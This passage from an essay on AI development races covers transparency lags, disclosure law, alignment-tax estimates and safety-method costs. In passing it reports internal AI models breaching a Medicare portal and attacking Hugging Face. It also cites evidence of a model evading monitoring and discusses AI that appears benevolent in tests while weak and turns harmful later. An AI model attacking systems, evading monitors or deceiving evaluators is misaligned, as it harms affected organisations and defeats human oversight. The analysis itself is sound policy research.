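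| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag at which the slowdown can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | It cannot hold at any lag |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 55 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

Transparency matters only between the two cutoffs, 0.10 and 0.25. In that range, a few months of secrecy can cause a barely worthwhile slowdown to fail. Racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, so prompt disclosure makes a slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee one.

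Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an embedded evaluator report on their internal progress. This would help a company that wanted to keep its word, because its rivals would have less reason to suspect it.

The assumption that hidden systems earn nothing and endanger nobody is doubtful. An internal research model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If secret systems are dangerous, a company that cheats faces the danger sooner, which makes cheating a little less attractive. But a secret system can help its developer build the next one, which would make the hidden lead grow faster than the race model allows. This second effect will probably become the larger one if AI does more of the research.

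### When faster news makes things worse

Incremental improvements in information do not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that can permanently stop development, where each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the news is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, although it would not be one if the companies could observe each other perfectly. A company that stopped would lose business to a rival that might continue for a long time before finding out, and would still be exposed to the danger the rival created.

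Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company fears its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. Two companies could still agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to carry on until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. When news travels slowly, waiting for confirmation means a long period of danger, which discourages delay. Faster news shortens that period, so each company prefers to let the other stop first, and the agreement fails.

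In one of their examples, the hazard is 1 a year, which gives a 63% chance of disaster within a year of racing, and each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is more than about 28 months, stopping together at once is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever. If it is between about 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If it is shorter, it can make sense for a company to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

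These numbers are invented, and the result depends on an intermediate level of trust, but it still gives a reason to be wary of modest improvements in transparency. A monthly report on each company's progress could be much more useful than an annual one, which might only encourage companies to wait and see.

### What if everyone published everything?

Publishing how to build a system goes further than publishing how capable it is, because it lets rivals build the system too. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead.

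This removes both reasons companies race in his model. Companies no longer compete for the commercial prize, because a discovery lets every company finish earlier by the same amount. With three companies, each has a one-in-three chance of winning however much research it does.

Sharing findings removes the hazard externality because it leads each company to weigh the benefit of finishing earlier against the added danger as the whole industry would. When research is private, a company that speeds up gets the full benefit of its own earlier finish but adds only a third of the danger that all three companies would create by speeding up together. When findings are shared, its extra research moves the common frontier only a third as far as if all three had sped up, so the benefit and the added danger are both a third as large.

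The companies therefore slow to the pace of the common rule, which in Gan's main scenario cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal. Companies publish after a delay, which gives them a head start. They keep some of their research private, and that research can still win them the prize. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out.

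The delay alone could bring back part of the race. Under Gan's assumptions, a three-month head start raises a company's chance of beating two evenly matched rivals from 33% to about 39%. Today's open-weight models fall far short of the ideal because they trail the best closed models by months and their developers don't have to explain how they trained them.

Gan's result explains why companies race, but it is weaker support for a policy of publishing everything, for two further reasons. A company that published everything while its rivals published nothing would give away its lead, so someone would have to make them all publish. The calculation also includes only catastrophes caused by developers losing control of frontier AI, so it ignores the danger immediate publication would create if criminals could use published methods to cause great harm.

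### How these results fit together

The models reach different conclusions because information affects the race differently in each. In the 2013 model and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, each team chooses its safety level once. Learning about a rival can frighten or reassure a team, but the team cannot offer to slow down if its rival does too. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can respond to each other, so they can also use information to reward restraint and punish cheating. In Gan's ideal case, publication gives rivals the discovery itself, so there is no lead to compete over.

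If a government expected no agreement and saw two developers nearly level in a decisive race, it might therefore have a reason not to publicise how close they were. But this secrecy would be harmful if the developers were trying to keep to a common pace.

Public tests already show frontier developers roughly how close they are to each other, so in practice they cannot have the ignorance that the first argument depends on. They can still hide their unreleased work, which is the information they would need to trust each other. On balance, secrecy about capability probably makes the current race more dangerous.

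### Failures and safety methods

Two cases from 2026 show how long it can take for news of a failure to get out. OpenAI's systems breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, in June, and OpenAI told the government on September 10, at least ten weeks later. Google confirmed in September that one of its tests had led to a breach in May, at least three months earlier. Both delays were longer than a model typically leads the field, though some of that time may have passed before the companies noticed or understood what had happened.

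Both breaches came before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. If Google had promptly published how its test went wrong, other companies could have checked their own tests for similar faults. Nobody can know whether this would have prevented the July attack, which involved several separate weaknesses. But a warning would have taken other developers very little time to read, and it would not have helped them build more capable systems.

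In models where customers abandon a developer caught skipping precautions, companies have a reason to hide failures as well as prevent them. A reporting rule works better if hiding a failure leaves a company worse off than admitting it, and if staff can report a mistake without ending their careers.

Safety methods are easier to share, because a company that publishes one can look responsible without admitting a fault. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. OpenAI has since published its estimate of what monitoring costs and evidence of how well GPT-6.2 Astra can evade it. This information helps a rival judge which safeguards are worth paying for and which are starting to fail.

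Shared safety research can lose some of its benefit if companies respond by speeding up. Gan calculates what would happen if safety research became 25% more productive for everyone. If companies didn't speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing companies would raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%. The extra speed would cancel about a quarter of the improvement, so sharing would still be clearly worthwhile.

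Some details are better kept from the public. A full description of a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks could help an attacker get around it. Companies could share such details privately with each other and with independent testers, and publish only how well the filter works.

### Unreleased models and the law

Little is public about how far companies' internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. As evidence that this gap matters, Fudenberg and Koh cite a METR study of AI agents that companies were using internally in February and March 2026. Outsiders know about one unreleased OpenAI model because it attacked Hugging Face, and about another, GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI announced that it was withholding it. They cannot tell how many similar models companies have not mentioned.

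The gap also changes over time. On the day of a release, a company may have nothing much better than its public model, but three months later it may have a far better one. Rivals would therefore learn little from a single comparison about whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. They would need regular measurements of the best internal model, made with the same tests.

Existing law requires some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death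 or serious injury.

The definition of a critical incident is narrow, mainly covering deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it also defines these largely by the harm they cause.

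The California law lets the state keep incident reports and summaries of internal risk confidential. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank and keeps dangerous details from attackers. But rivals cannot learn from a confidential report whether a competitor has secretly sped up. The lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model therefore stays just as long, unless the regulator can tell the other companies that a competitor has broken an agreed limit or can enforce the limit itself.

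## Should safety work plan for a race from the start, or solve the control problem first?

Some people think safety work should account for competition from the start. Others would first find a way to make very capable AI do what its developers intend, and deal with rivals afterwards. Someone who designs reporting rules or agreements between AI companies could spend those years studying how to control very capable AI instead.

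Planning for competition can mean looking for safety methods that are cheap and quick enough to use during a race, or trying to slow the race itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the control problem, now favours slowing the race. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, reports that MIRI's leaders want a global pause as the first step. In January 2024, MIRI's leaders argued that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the smarter people who result.

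It is harder to find anyone who fully holds the opposite view. OpenAI's former "superalignment" team came close. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The plan addressed the technical problem and did not try to change how rivals behave. Paul Christiano also gives technical work a large role, though he thinks any solution needs progress on both the technical problem and rivals' behavior.

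### An early warning about arms races

The dispute is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) described several authors who wanted regulation to slow AI down to allow time to make it safe. Their critics replied that this would fail because jurisdictions compete with one another.

Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote that developers could very probably avoid the risks of advanced AI if they had plenty of time and made a careful, centralised effort, giving up dangerous lines of development for safer ones. But they warned that "the context of an arms race might not permit such caution." An accident would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner.

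They also expected the developers with the lowest estimates of the risk to take the lead. If the true chance of disaster is 10% and five developers' estimates fall at random between 0 and 20%, the lowest estimate will be about 3% on average. The leading developer will therefore probably underestimate the danger, even though the group as a whole does not.

There is little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a catastrophe. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to choose between the bomb and human survival. A more formal analysis confirmed the result only after the tests.

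Shulman and Armstrong outlined a model in which the risk depends on the number of competitors, luck, how much speed a developer gains by taking risks, and how much each developer wants to be the first to build safe AI. Armstrong and colleagues, including Shulman, developed all of these factors except luck in their 2013 race model.

The 2011 argument that the race is the main obstacle depends on the assumption that time and care would solve the technical problem. Someone who doubts that assumption has less reason to plan for a race from the start.

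### The case for planning around rivals now

Developers may never adopt a safety method that puts them at too great a disadvantage. In *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger gives the example of keeping people involved in decisions. An AI system may act in milliseconds, while an organisation can take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do. Even a system that needed a second for each decision could make about 600,000 decisions in a week. A company that waited for human approval would fall far behind one that didn't, so the method would be of little use in a race even if it worked perfectly.

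However, the first version of a method often takes a lot of time or computing power, and researchers can reduce those demands once they know what works. This is plausible when the main demand is computing power, but less so when the method relies on human approval, because removing the wait would also remove the protection. Researchers can often tell early which kind of demand a method makes, and it seems worth finding out before they work on it for years.

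Competition also affects how much time researchers have. In Gan's main scenario, the dangerous period lasts 18 months in a race and 69 months under a common rule. A three-year safety project started at the beginning of the period would finish too late in the race but in time under the rule.

But nobody knows the deadline for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047, and adds that many people now expect AGI within a decade. A research plan built around the 2047 date might already need replacing.

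A stronger reason to start early is that institutions move slowly. Krueger notes that governments have still not dealt with climate change after roughly 40 years of scientific consensus, and that AI safety does not yet have such a consensus. Governments may also be unable to copy existing treaties, and inventing an institution usually takes longer than joining one. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argue that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI, and they propose new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

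Governments that start early may write the wrong rule. Shulman and Armstrong warned that an AI system could appear benevolent during safety tests while it was weak, then cause great harm once it was powerful. A treaty that required developers to pass such tests might certify dangerous systems. This is a good reason not to fix technical standards too soon, but a weaker reason to delay inspections, incident reporting or contacts between governments, because these would be useful under almost any standard.

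Waiting is also risky because developers and governments may get used to hiding their work, which could rule out an agreement that was possible earlier. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a hazard of 0.15 a year, a slowdown can hold only if companies discover cheating within about 22 months. Shulman and Armstrong thought that checking compliance would require very intrusive monitoring of researchers and computers. They also feared that a country could secretly break a treaty and become too powerful to punish before anyone found out.

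Agreement could still become easier later, because the danger might be more obvious and AI might help. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems could make monitoring easier, and Carlsmith adds that they could help with negotiation and with evaluating risks. But he doubts that this help would achieve much if the main obstacle is a lack of political will, since governments may already have the technical means to arrange a pause.

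### The case for working on control first

An agreement can give researchers more time, but they would still have to work out how to make AI safe. Even a single developer with no competitors would need to solve the control problem. Carlsmith compares the problem to exploring a dark cave partly covered in toxic slime. Safety research is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Explorers who stand still can survive, but they can't go any further without the lamp.

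The difficulty of the control problem doesn't mean it has to be solved first. If the technical work takes ten years and building the institutions takes eight, doing one after the other takes 18 years, while doing both at once takes ten. MIRI's leaders go further and argue that if people are not yet capable of solving the control problem, they need a pause before the technical work can succeed.

Another reason to start with control is that forecasts of who will race are unreliable. Shulman and Armstrong wrote about competition between states. A reader commenting on their 2011 text asked whether a corporate arms race deserved attention too, and gave IBM's Blue Brain project as an example. The reader was right that companies would compete, but IBM is not among today's leaders, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist at the time, so a detailed plan for managing the rivals of 2011 would have been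 of little use.

A more general plan would still have applied, because the danger in the race models depends on how many developers there are and how close they are, not on who they are. Technical researchers have to make forecasts too, because a safety method for the wrong kind of AI could be as useless as a treaty between the wrong parties. Krueger complained in 2023 that much safety work concentrated on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, although he expected AI to change significantly.

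Planning for a race could also lead researchers to abandon slow methods, and a slow method may be the only safe one. Suppose a quick project would take three years and have a 30% chance of success, while a slow one would take ten years and have an 80% chance. If dangerous AI might arrive in either 5 or 15 years, the slow project is more likely to succeed in time whenever the chance of the later date is above 37.5%, so it can be the better choice even for someone who thinks the early date is more likely.

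At even odds, the quick project has a 30% chance of producing a usable method in time and the slow one has a 40% chance. If there are enough people to do both, and the two projects' chances of success are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in time is 58%. Under these invented numbers, it would be a mistake for the whole field to assume either a race or plenty of time.

### Can talk of a race help to cause one?

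In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They warn that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also look for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethics guidelines that draws on their work, adds that race rhetoric may lead people to treat ethical considerations as impediments and drop them.

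This could happen in the assurance game, where a developer does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. Suppose B thinks A is 60% likely to be careful. B expects a payoff of 2.8 from being careful and 2.6 from hurrying, so it is careful. If A then announces that it is preparing for a race and B's estimate falls to 40%, B expects 2.2 from being careful and 2.4 from hurrying, so it hurries, even though neither developer's payoffs for each outcome have changed.

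*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a related objection to treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race too, which lowers the value of racing. Supporters of racing assume that it is the better choice whatever the rival does.

This can matter even with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival sees what the developer does and responds. Suppose a rival is 80% likely to be careful towards a careful developer and 20% likely to be careful towards a hasty one. With the payoffs used earlier, the expected payoff is 2.6 for care and 2.4 for haste. Care is the better choice whenever it raises the chance of a careful rival by more than 50 percentage points. That is a large effect, so we can't conclude that restraint is usually the better choice. The players studied by Fernández Domingos and Han responded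 to their rivals' last moves, but by much less than 50 points.

American politics gives some support to the worry about rhetoric. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the arms-race narrative as a central argument for limiting regulation in the United States. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who argued in 2025 that the country should beat China through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Rendall and colleagues report that a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into a race.

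These examples show that politicians use the idea of a race to oppose regulation, but not that the same politicians would support regulation if nobody talked about a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a limited number of talented researchers.

Refusing to discuss competition would not end it, and would make it harder to design safety methods that developers can use while competing. What people say about the race probably matters more than whether they discuss it. If a government announces that the winner will dominate the world, its rivals have a reason to hurry. A researcher can give everyone a reason to slow down by arguing that a reckless winner would probably lose control of its own AI. Designing a safety method that requires few resources does not threaten anyone.

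### How cheap does a safe method have to be?

Developers might use a safe method without any agreement if it put them at a small enough competitive disadvantage. Christiano explains how small that disadvantage would have to be in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, published on Arbital, a former website for explaining technical subjects. He divides solutions to the control problem into technical ones, which make safe AI more competitive, and social ones, which stop people from using unsafe AI.

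Christiano calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other that people could build with the available technology. A system that costs twice as much as the cheapest one for the same task is 50% efficient. He calls a system safe if it works towards what its user wants and the user keeps control of nearly all the money or influence it acquires. He measures safety as the share of the system's output that the user can expect to keep. A safety level of 50% could mean that the system always diverts half its output to other ends, or that there is an even chance it will divert everything.

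In his simple model, the user's return equals a system's efficiency multiplied by its safety. Suppose one system is completely safe but 90% efficient, and another is fully efficient but 95% safe. The user gets 0.9 units from the first and 0.95 from the second. A user who cares only about returns will therefore pick the less safe system, even though it directs 0.05 units to purposes the user did not choose.

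If the completely safe system were also fully efficient, the user would have no such temptation. Christiano thinks this would deal with the most serious concerns about AI risk, however badly society coordinated. If society could instead stop everyone from investing in unsafe systems, it wouldn't matter how inefficient the safe ones were. Between these extremes, better coordination can make up for less efficient safe systems, and vice versa.

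Christiano thinks society could probably cope if safe systems were 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, but probably not if the gap were tenfold. Informal pressure might be enough to offset a small gap. For example, engineers generally prefer to work on projects they think benefit people, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. Regulation in the places where AI is most productive might also be enough. A tenfold gap would probably require strict international controls, and he compares the difficulty of agreeing on them to that of nuclear disarmament.

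He concludes that researchers should aim high but don't need perfection. Raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% would do more good than raising it from 1% to 10%, because society probably couldn't cope with the gap left at 10%. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) describes research with this goal as reducing the alignment tax.

The table uses invented chances of a good outcome to show how the two kinds of work interact:

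| | Weak coordination | Better coordination |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe AI is 10% efficient** | 10% | 30% |
| **Safe AI is 90% efficient** | 80% | 90% |

Starting from the top left, a technical breakthrough adds 70 percentage points and better coordination adds 20. After the breakthrough, better coordination adds only 10. Success at either one reduces the value of the other but doesn't eliminate it.

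A smaller gain can be the better one to pursue if it is more likely to be achieved. For example, a funder that thought its money had a 10% chance of producing the breakthrough or a 50% chance of producing better coordination would expect to gain 7 points from technical work and 10 points from coordination. People who disagree about what to do first may therefore be disagreeing about which kind of work is more likely to succeed.

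### Why a tenfold gap would be so hard to control

Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's economy would multiply relative influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. He gets the lower figure by comparing the advantage with average economic growth, and the higher one by comparing it with the returns on other investments.

His figures are easy to reproduce with continuous compounding. If ordinary resources grow at a rate *r* a year and unsafe AI systems earn ten times as much, the ratio of unsafe to ordinary resources grows at 9*r*. After ten years, it has increased by a factor of:

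exp(90*r*)

This is about 37 if *r* is 4% and about 1,000 if *r* is 7.7%. Compounding once a year instead gives about 20 and 144, so the top of Christiano's range depends heavily on continuous reinvestment.

The next table applies the continuous version to a world where 1% of resources starts out in unsafe systems and their owners reinvest everything:

| Advantage of unsafe systems | Ordinary growth rate | Unsafe share after ten years | Time until unsafe share reaches half |
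|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.04% | About 1,150 years |
| 10% | 7.7% | 1.08% | About 600 years |
| Tenfold | 4% | 27% | About 13 years |
| Tenfold | 7.7% | 91% | About 7 years |

Governments would have centuries to respond to a 10% advantage, but with a tenfold advantage they would have to stop almost all unsafe investment within a few years. If AI made the whole economy grow ten times as fast, every time in the last column would be a tenth as long. A 10% advantage would still leave at least 60 years, but a tenfold advantage could leave only eight months.

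The calculation describes a gradual loss of influence. It is much less reassuring about a sudden catastrophe, because an unsafe system that could kill everyone would not need to control half the economy first. Preventing such a catastrophe requires nearly every developer to accept the extra cost of safety. If each developer is independently 95% likely to pay for a safe system that costs 10% more, the chance that all of them do is 77% with five developers and 36% with 20. Cheap safety would still help a great deal, but somebody would have to deal with the few developers who refused it.

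Krueger objects instead to the term "alignment tax", because it suggests that a developer can spend a known amount of resources and be sure that its system is aligned. Part of the work of safety is finding out whether the system is safe at all. A developer can't compare the efficiency of safe and unsafe AI if it doesn't know which of its systems are safe.

Not everyone agrees that cheap, safe AI would make coordination largely unnecessary. Krueger imagines everyone waking up a thousand times smarter, and doubts that current laws and norms could cope with people exploiting flaws that nobody exploits today. If only one person became that much smarter, power could become extremely concentrated. Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* describes a similar concern. Critch, who has written about these risks with Krueger, thinks the most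 likely source of existential risk is the harm that competing AI systems and their owners could do to others. A system that does exactly what its owner wants can still harm everyone else if the owner's interests require it.

Christiano's figures of 10% and tenfold are judgements, and he gives no data for either. OpenAI's experience offers a little support for his optimism about small gaps. After the Hugging Face attack, it accepted monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of some work, which makes that work about 83% efficient in Christiano's terms. But OpenAI had just suffered a public failure, and the added cost applied to only part of its business.

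### Could one careful project finish far ahead?

Christiano makes an exception for extremely fast progress. If AI went from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days or weeks, the first developer might become dominant before anyone caught up. It could then use even a very inefficient safety method. His example is a project that would take over the world in ten weeks with safe AI or in one week with unsafe AI. The nine-week delay would matter only if a rival were close behind.

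In that example, the careful project needs a lead of more than nine weeks over a rival that takes no precautions. The median lead at the frontier is about seven weeks when counted by model, which would be too short. The average is closer to three months when counted by company, which would be long enough. Public releases are a poor guide to who would start first, but these figures suggest that nobody can count on having enough time.

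If progress were this fast, safety researchers should care more about getting any safe method to work at all. Raising efficiency from 0.001% to 10% might then achieve almost everything needed. Christiano doesn't think this kind of progress is likely. He is also somewhat sceptical that an early AI project could or should take over the world.

Shulman and Armstrong considered a milder version, in which early AI gives some countries a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those countries could then enforce safety rules and "go slow" on later steps. Slower progress could also let a careful project keep its lead for years, until safe AI became efficient.

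The hope that a careful developer will win is a weak reason to ignore competition, because that developer would have to race until it was ahead. If several developers each consider themselves the careful one, they will race against one another, each planning to be careful once it is ahead. They may also cut the precautions that were supposed to distinguish them from other developers.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

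People would disagree less on several of these points if they knew more about how much expense and delay safety will add to AI. If researchers could show that a safe system costs 10% more than an unsafe one, there would be less need for strict international controls. If safe AI turned out to need human approval at every step, stopping the race would matter far more. The expense and delay added by today's methods provide some evidence, but they may be a poor guide to what controlling much more capable systems will require.

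The speed of progress is another factual question, but answering it wouldn't settle which approach is better. If progress is very fast, there would be no time to negotiate in the final weeks. That favours whatever technical method the leader has available, but it also means any agreement would have to be in place beforehand. Someone who expects fast progress can therefore reasonably want either more technical work or more diplomacy now. Slow progress gives institutions time to develop, but it also means developers are tempted for longer to replace safe systems with more efficient ones.

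People also disagree about whether an agreement is feasible. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China. His observation is weaker evidence of what governments would do after a serious accident than of where they stand now.

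MIRI's plan depends on a global pause. Christiano would be surprised if international coordination could block unsafe AI that was many times more efficient than safe AI. MIRI's leaders could be right that the technical problem is too hard for people today, and Christiano could also be right about the limits of coordination. In that case, neither approach would work without a change, such as a less demanding partial solution or a warning serious enough to change governments' minds.

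### Which are about who should do what?

Even people who agreed on all these facts could disagree about what a particular person should work on. A mathematician who knows nothing about diplomacy might do best to study control, and a former arms inspector might do best to design inspections. Neither choice implies that one problem should wait for the other. Carlsmith similarly thinks people can work towards milestones such as a global pause and a safe automated researcher at the same time.

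Choosing which to do first is harder for a funder with a limited budget or a government with few officials who understand AI. They should compare how much an extra person would add to each kind of work, which depends on how many people are already doing it. Krueger thought in 2023 that almost all the technical safety work people usually discussed was about making systems safe, and he wanted much more technical work that supported governance.

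Some safety work doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. Inspectors need ways to check what a company has trained, and governments need tests that show when a system is dangerous. Developing these tools is technical work, but they are useful mainly because rivals don't trust one another. If technical researchers leave competition entirely to diplomats, the diplomats may negotiate an agreement that nobody knows how to check.

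Researchers who work only on control can still help by measuring and reporting how much their methods slow a system down and how much human time they require. Others can then judge whether companies would adopt a method voluntarily or only under a common rule. Researchers can keep developing a method that is too slow or labor-intensive for a race, provided someone is also working on the conditions under which developers could use it.

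## What does a safety measure designed for a race look like?

A careful developer can fall behind because its AI performs worse, costs more or comes out later. A safety method may do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single figure for the alignment tax can be misleading.

### Performance, money and time

When he led OpenAI's safety team, Jan Leike divided the alignment tax into three kinds. The performance tax is the loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the same system. The development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the system's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it.

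Leike measures the performance tax by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to catch up. If it does as well as the unaligned model by writing two answers every time and keeping the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts, but only on 10% of tasks, the tax is 30%, because it makes three extra attempts on a tenth of the tasks. (Leike gives 40% for this case, but that includes the first attempt, which the unaligned model has to make too.)

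Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, uses a similar list. A system can compete on performance, on cost (of building it and running it) or on date, meaning how soon its developers can create it. He adds that the importance of each depends on the kind of contest:

| Contest | What matters most |
|---|---|
| AI improves so fast that the first project gains a decisive advantage | Date |
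| AI gradually takes over the economy over several decades | Performance and cost |
| A few powerful groups spend years outmanoeuvring one another with AI advisers | Performance |

If a project's system is twice as capable as its rival's and half the price but takes 100 days longer to build, the project loses in the fast case but would probably win in the gradual case.

### A good method that arrives too late

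One of Kokotajlo's examples is value learning, which means training the most advanced AI systems to have human values. His rough impression is that it would sacrifice little performance and cost little, but would take a long time because it is hard to get right.

Suppose a company has a new model that would lead Epoch AI's index by 2 points if it came out today. Value learning would not lower the model's score, but it would take 100 days longer than the method the company's rivals use. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, or 3.8 points in 100 days, so the model would come out 1.8 points behind. To keep any lead, the company would have to finish the extra work within 52 days.

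In today's market, the company would lose some sales but could try again with its next model, whereas in Kokotajlo's fast case it would not get another chance.

The company could reduce the delay by starting earlier. If its researchers did 60 of the 100 days' work on an older model, or while the new one was still in pretraining, the release would be only 40 days late and the company would keep a lead of about half a point. It could also reuse earlier work. Leike reports that OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3, and could later align a model in about three months with the data and code it already had. But he warns that such savings may not last, because developers will need new alignment techniques once AI does work that people struggle to judge.

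An AI system used only for safety research inside a company is a partial exception. Leike points out that such a system doesn't compete for customers, so a performance tax matters less. A long delay still matters, because capabilities may advance in the meantime.

### What safety has cost so far

The older figures describe much weaker systems. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The first version scored worse than GPT-3 on some tests of translation and question answering, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the alignment training. In some other studies, alignment training improved a model's scores, so the performance tax was negative.

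The clearest recent figure for how much computing power a safety measure adds is OpenAI's estimate for its new monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives the figure as 20% of the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, meaning the computing power used to run a model rather than to update it. Reinforcement learning does both, so if running the model took 60% of the computing power in a training run, monitoring would add 12% to the run's total. The amount added also varies between kinds of work.

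Monitoring can also take time. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A daily false alarm that took two hours to clear up would stop the affected work for an hour and a half, about 6% of the day.

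Skipping precautions can be expensive too. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power just to investigate the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The company also lost two weeks on some of its training.

Even so, monitoring may lose a company more work than it saves by preventing pauses. If it added the full 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered, a company with a fixed amount of computing power would lose nearly nine weeks' worth of that work in a year. Monitoring would have to prevent more than four two-week pauses a year to make up for this. It looks much more worthwhile if the company also counts lawsuits, lost customers and the harm to organisations its AI breaks into. But much of that harm falls on others, so a company under pressure may not count it.

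### Can safety work speed up the race?

A safety method that makes AI more useful is easy for a company to adopt, but it may also help the company build more dangerous systems. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh call this the relative progress problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023). Suppose an alignment project brings better safeguards three months closer and dangerous capabilities four months closer. The project has then set safeguards back a month relative to dangerous capabilities.

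Guest and colleagues describe several ways this could happen:

- More useful AI earns more money, which pays for the next system, and may help researchers build it.
- Safety research can produce ideas for stronger systems. Research into how models work internally inspired one method for handling longer texts.
- Researchers may get safety funding for work that mainly improves capability.
- Warnings about how powerful AI could become may make people want to build it. Concern about large-scale risks was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

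Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, improved safety but probably also made the race more intense. It makes models more likely to refuse harmful requests and better at ordinary tasks, and OpenAI used it to create ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" and concentrated much more on AI products.

One reply, from Guest and colleagues, is that many people are already trying to make AI more capable, so accidental discoveries by safety researchers may not add much. They also note that AI's potential power already gets plenty of attention. These points answer the worries about new ideas and warnings fairly well, but they don't answer the worry about money, because a safety technique that makes a product much more useful can bring in a lot of investment.

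Guest and colleagues still think alignment work is very beneficial overall. They recommend that governments and charities fund work that reduces risk the most relative to how much it increases usefulness, such as research on detecting unusual behaviour in AI. Companies already have good reasons to pay for work that makes their products more useful. This suggests that outside funders should look for methods that would cost companies a small amount of money, because companies will adopt profitable methods without help and are unlikely to adopt very expensive ones voluntarily.

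A safety improvement can also do harm by making a dangerous system just safe enough for a company to release. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. Suppose a release would be worth 10 units to the company and 20 to the world, while a disaster would cost the company 100 and the world 1,000. At a 15% risk of disaster, the company's expected loss is 15, so it doesn't release the system. If safety work halves the risk, the company's expected loss falls to 7.5 and it releases the system. But the world's expected loss is then 75, which is more than the benefit of 20. The release is good for the world only if the risk is below 2%, so the safety work helps only if it continues past the point where the company is willing to release, or if a regulator blocks the release until the risk is that low.

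### Anthropic's promise about its competitors

The leading companies' safety policies already take rivals into account. Anthropic's original policy was stricter. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models got ahead of its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did.

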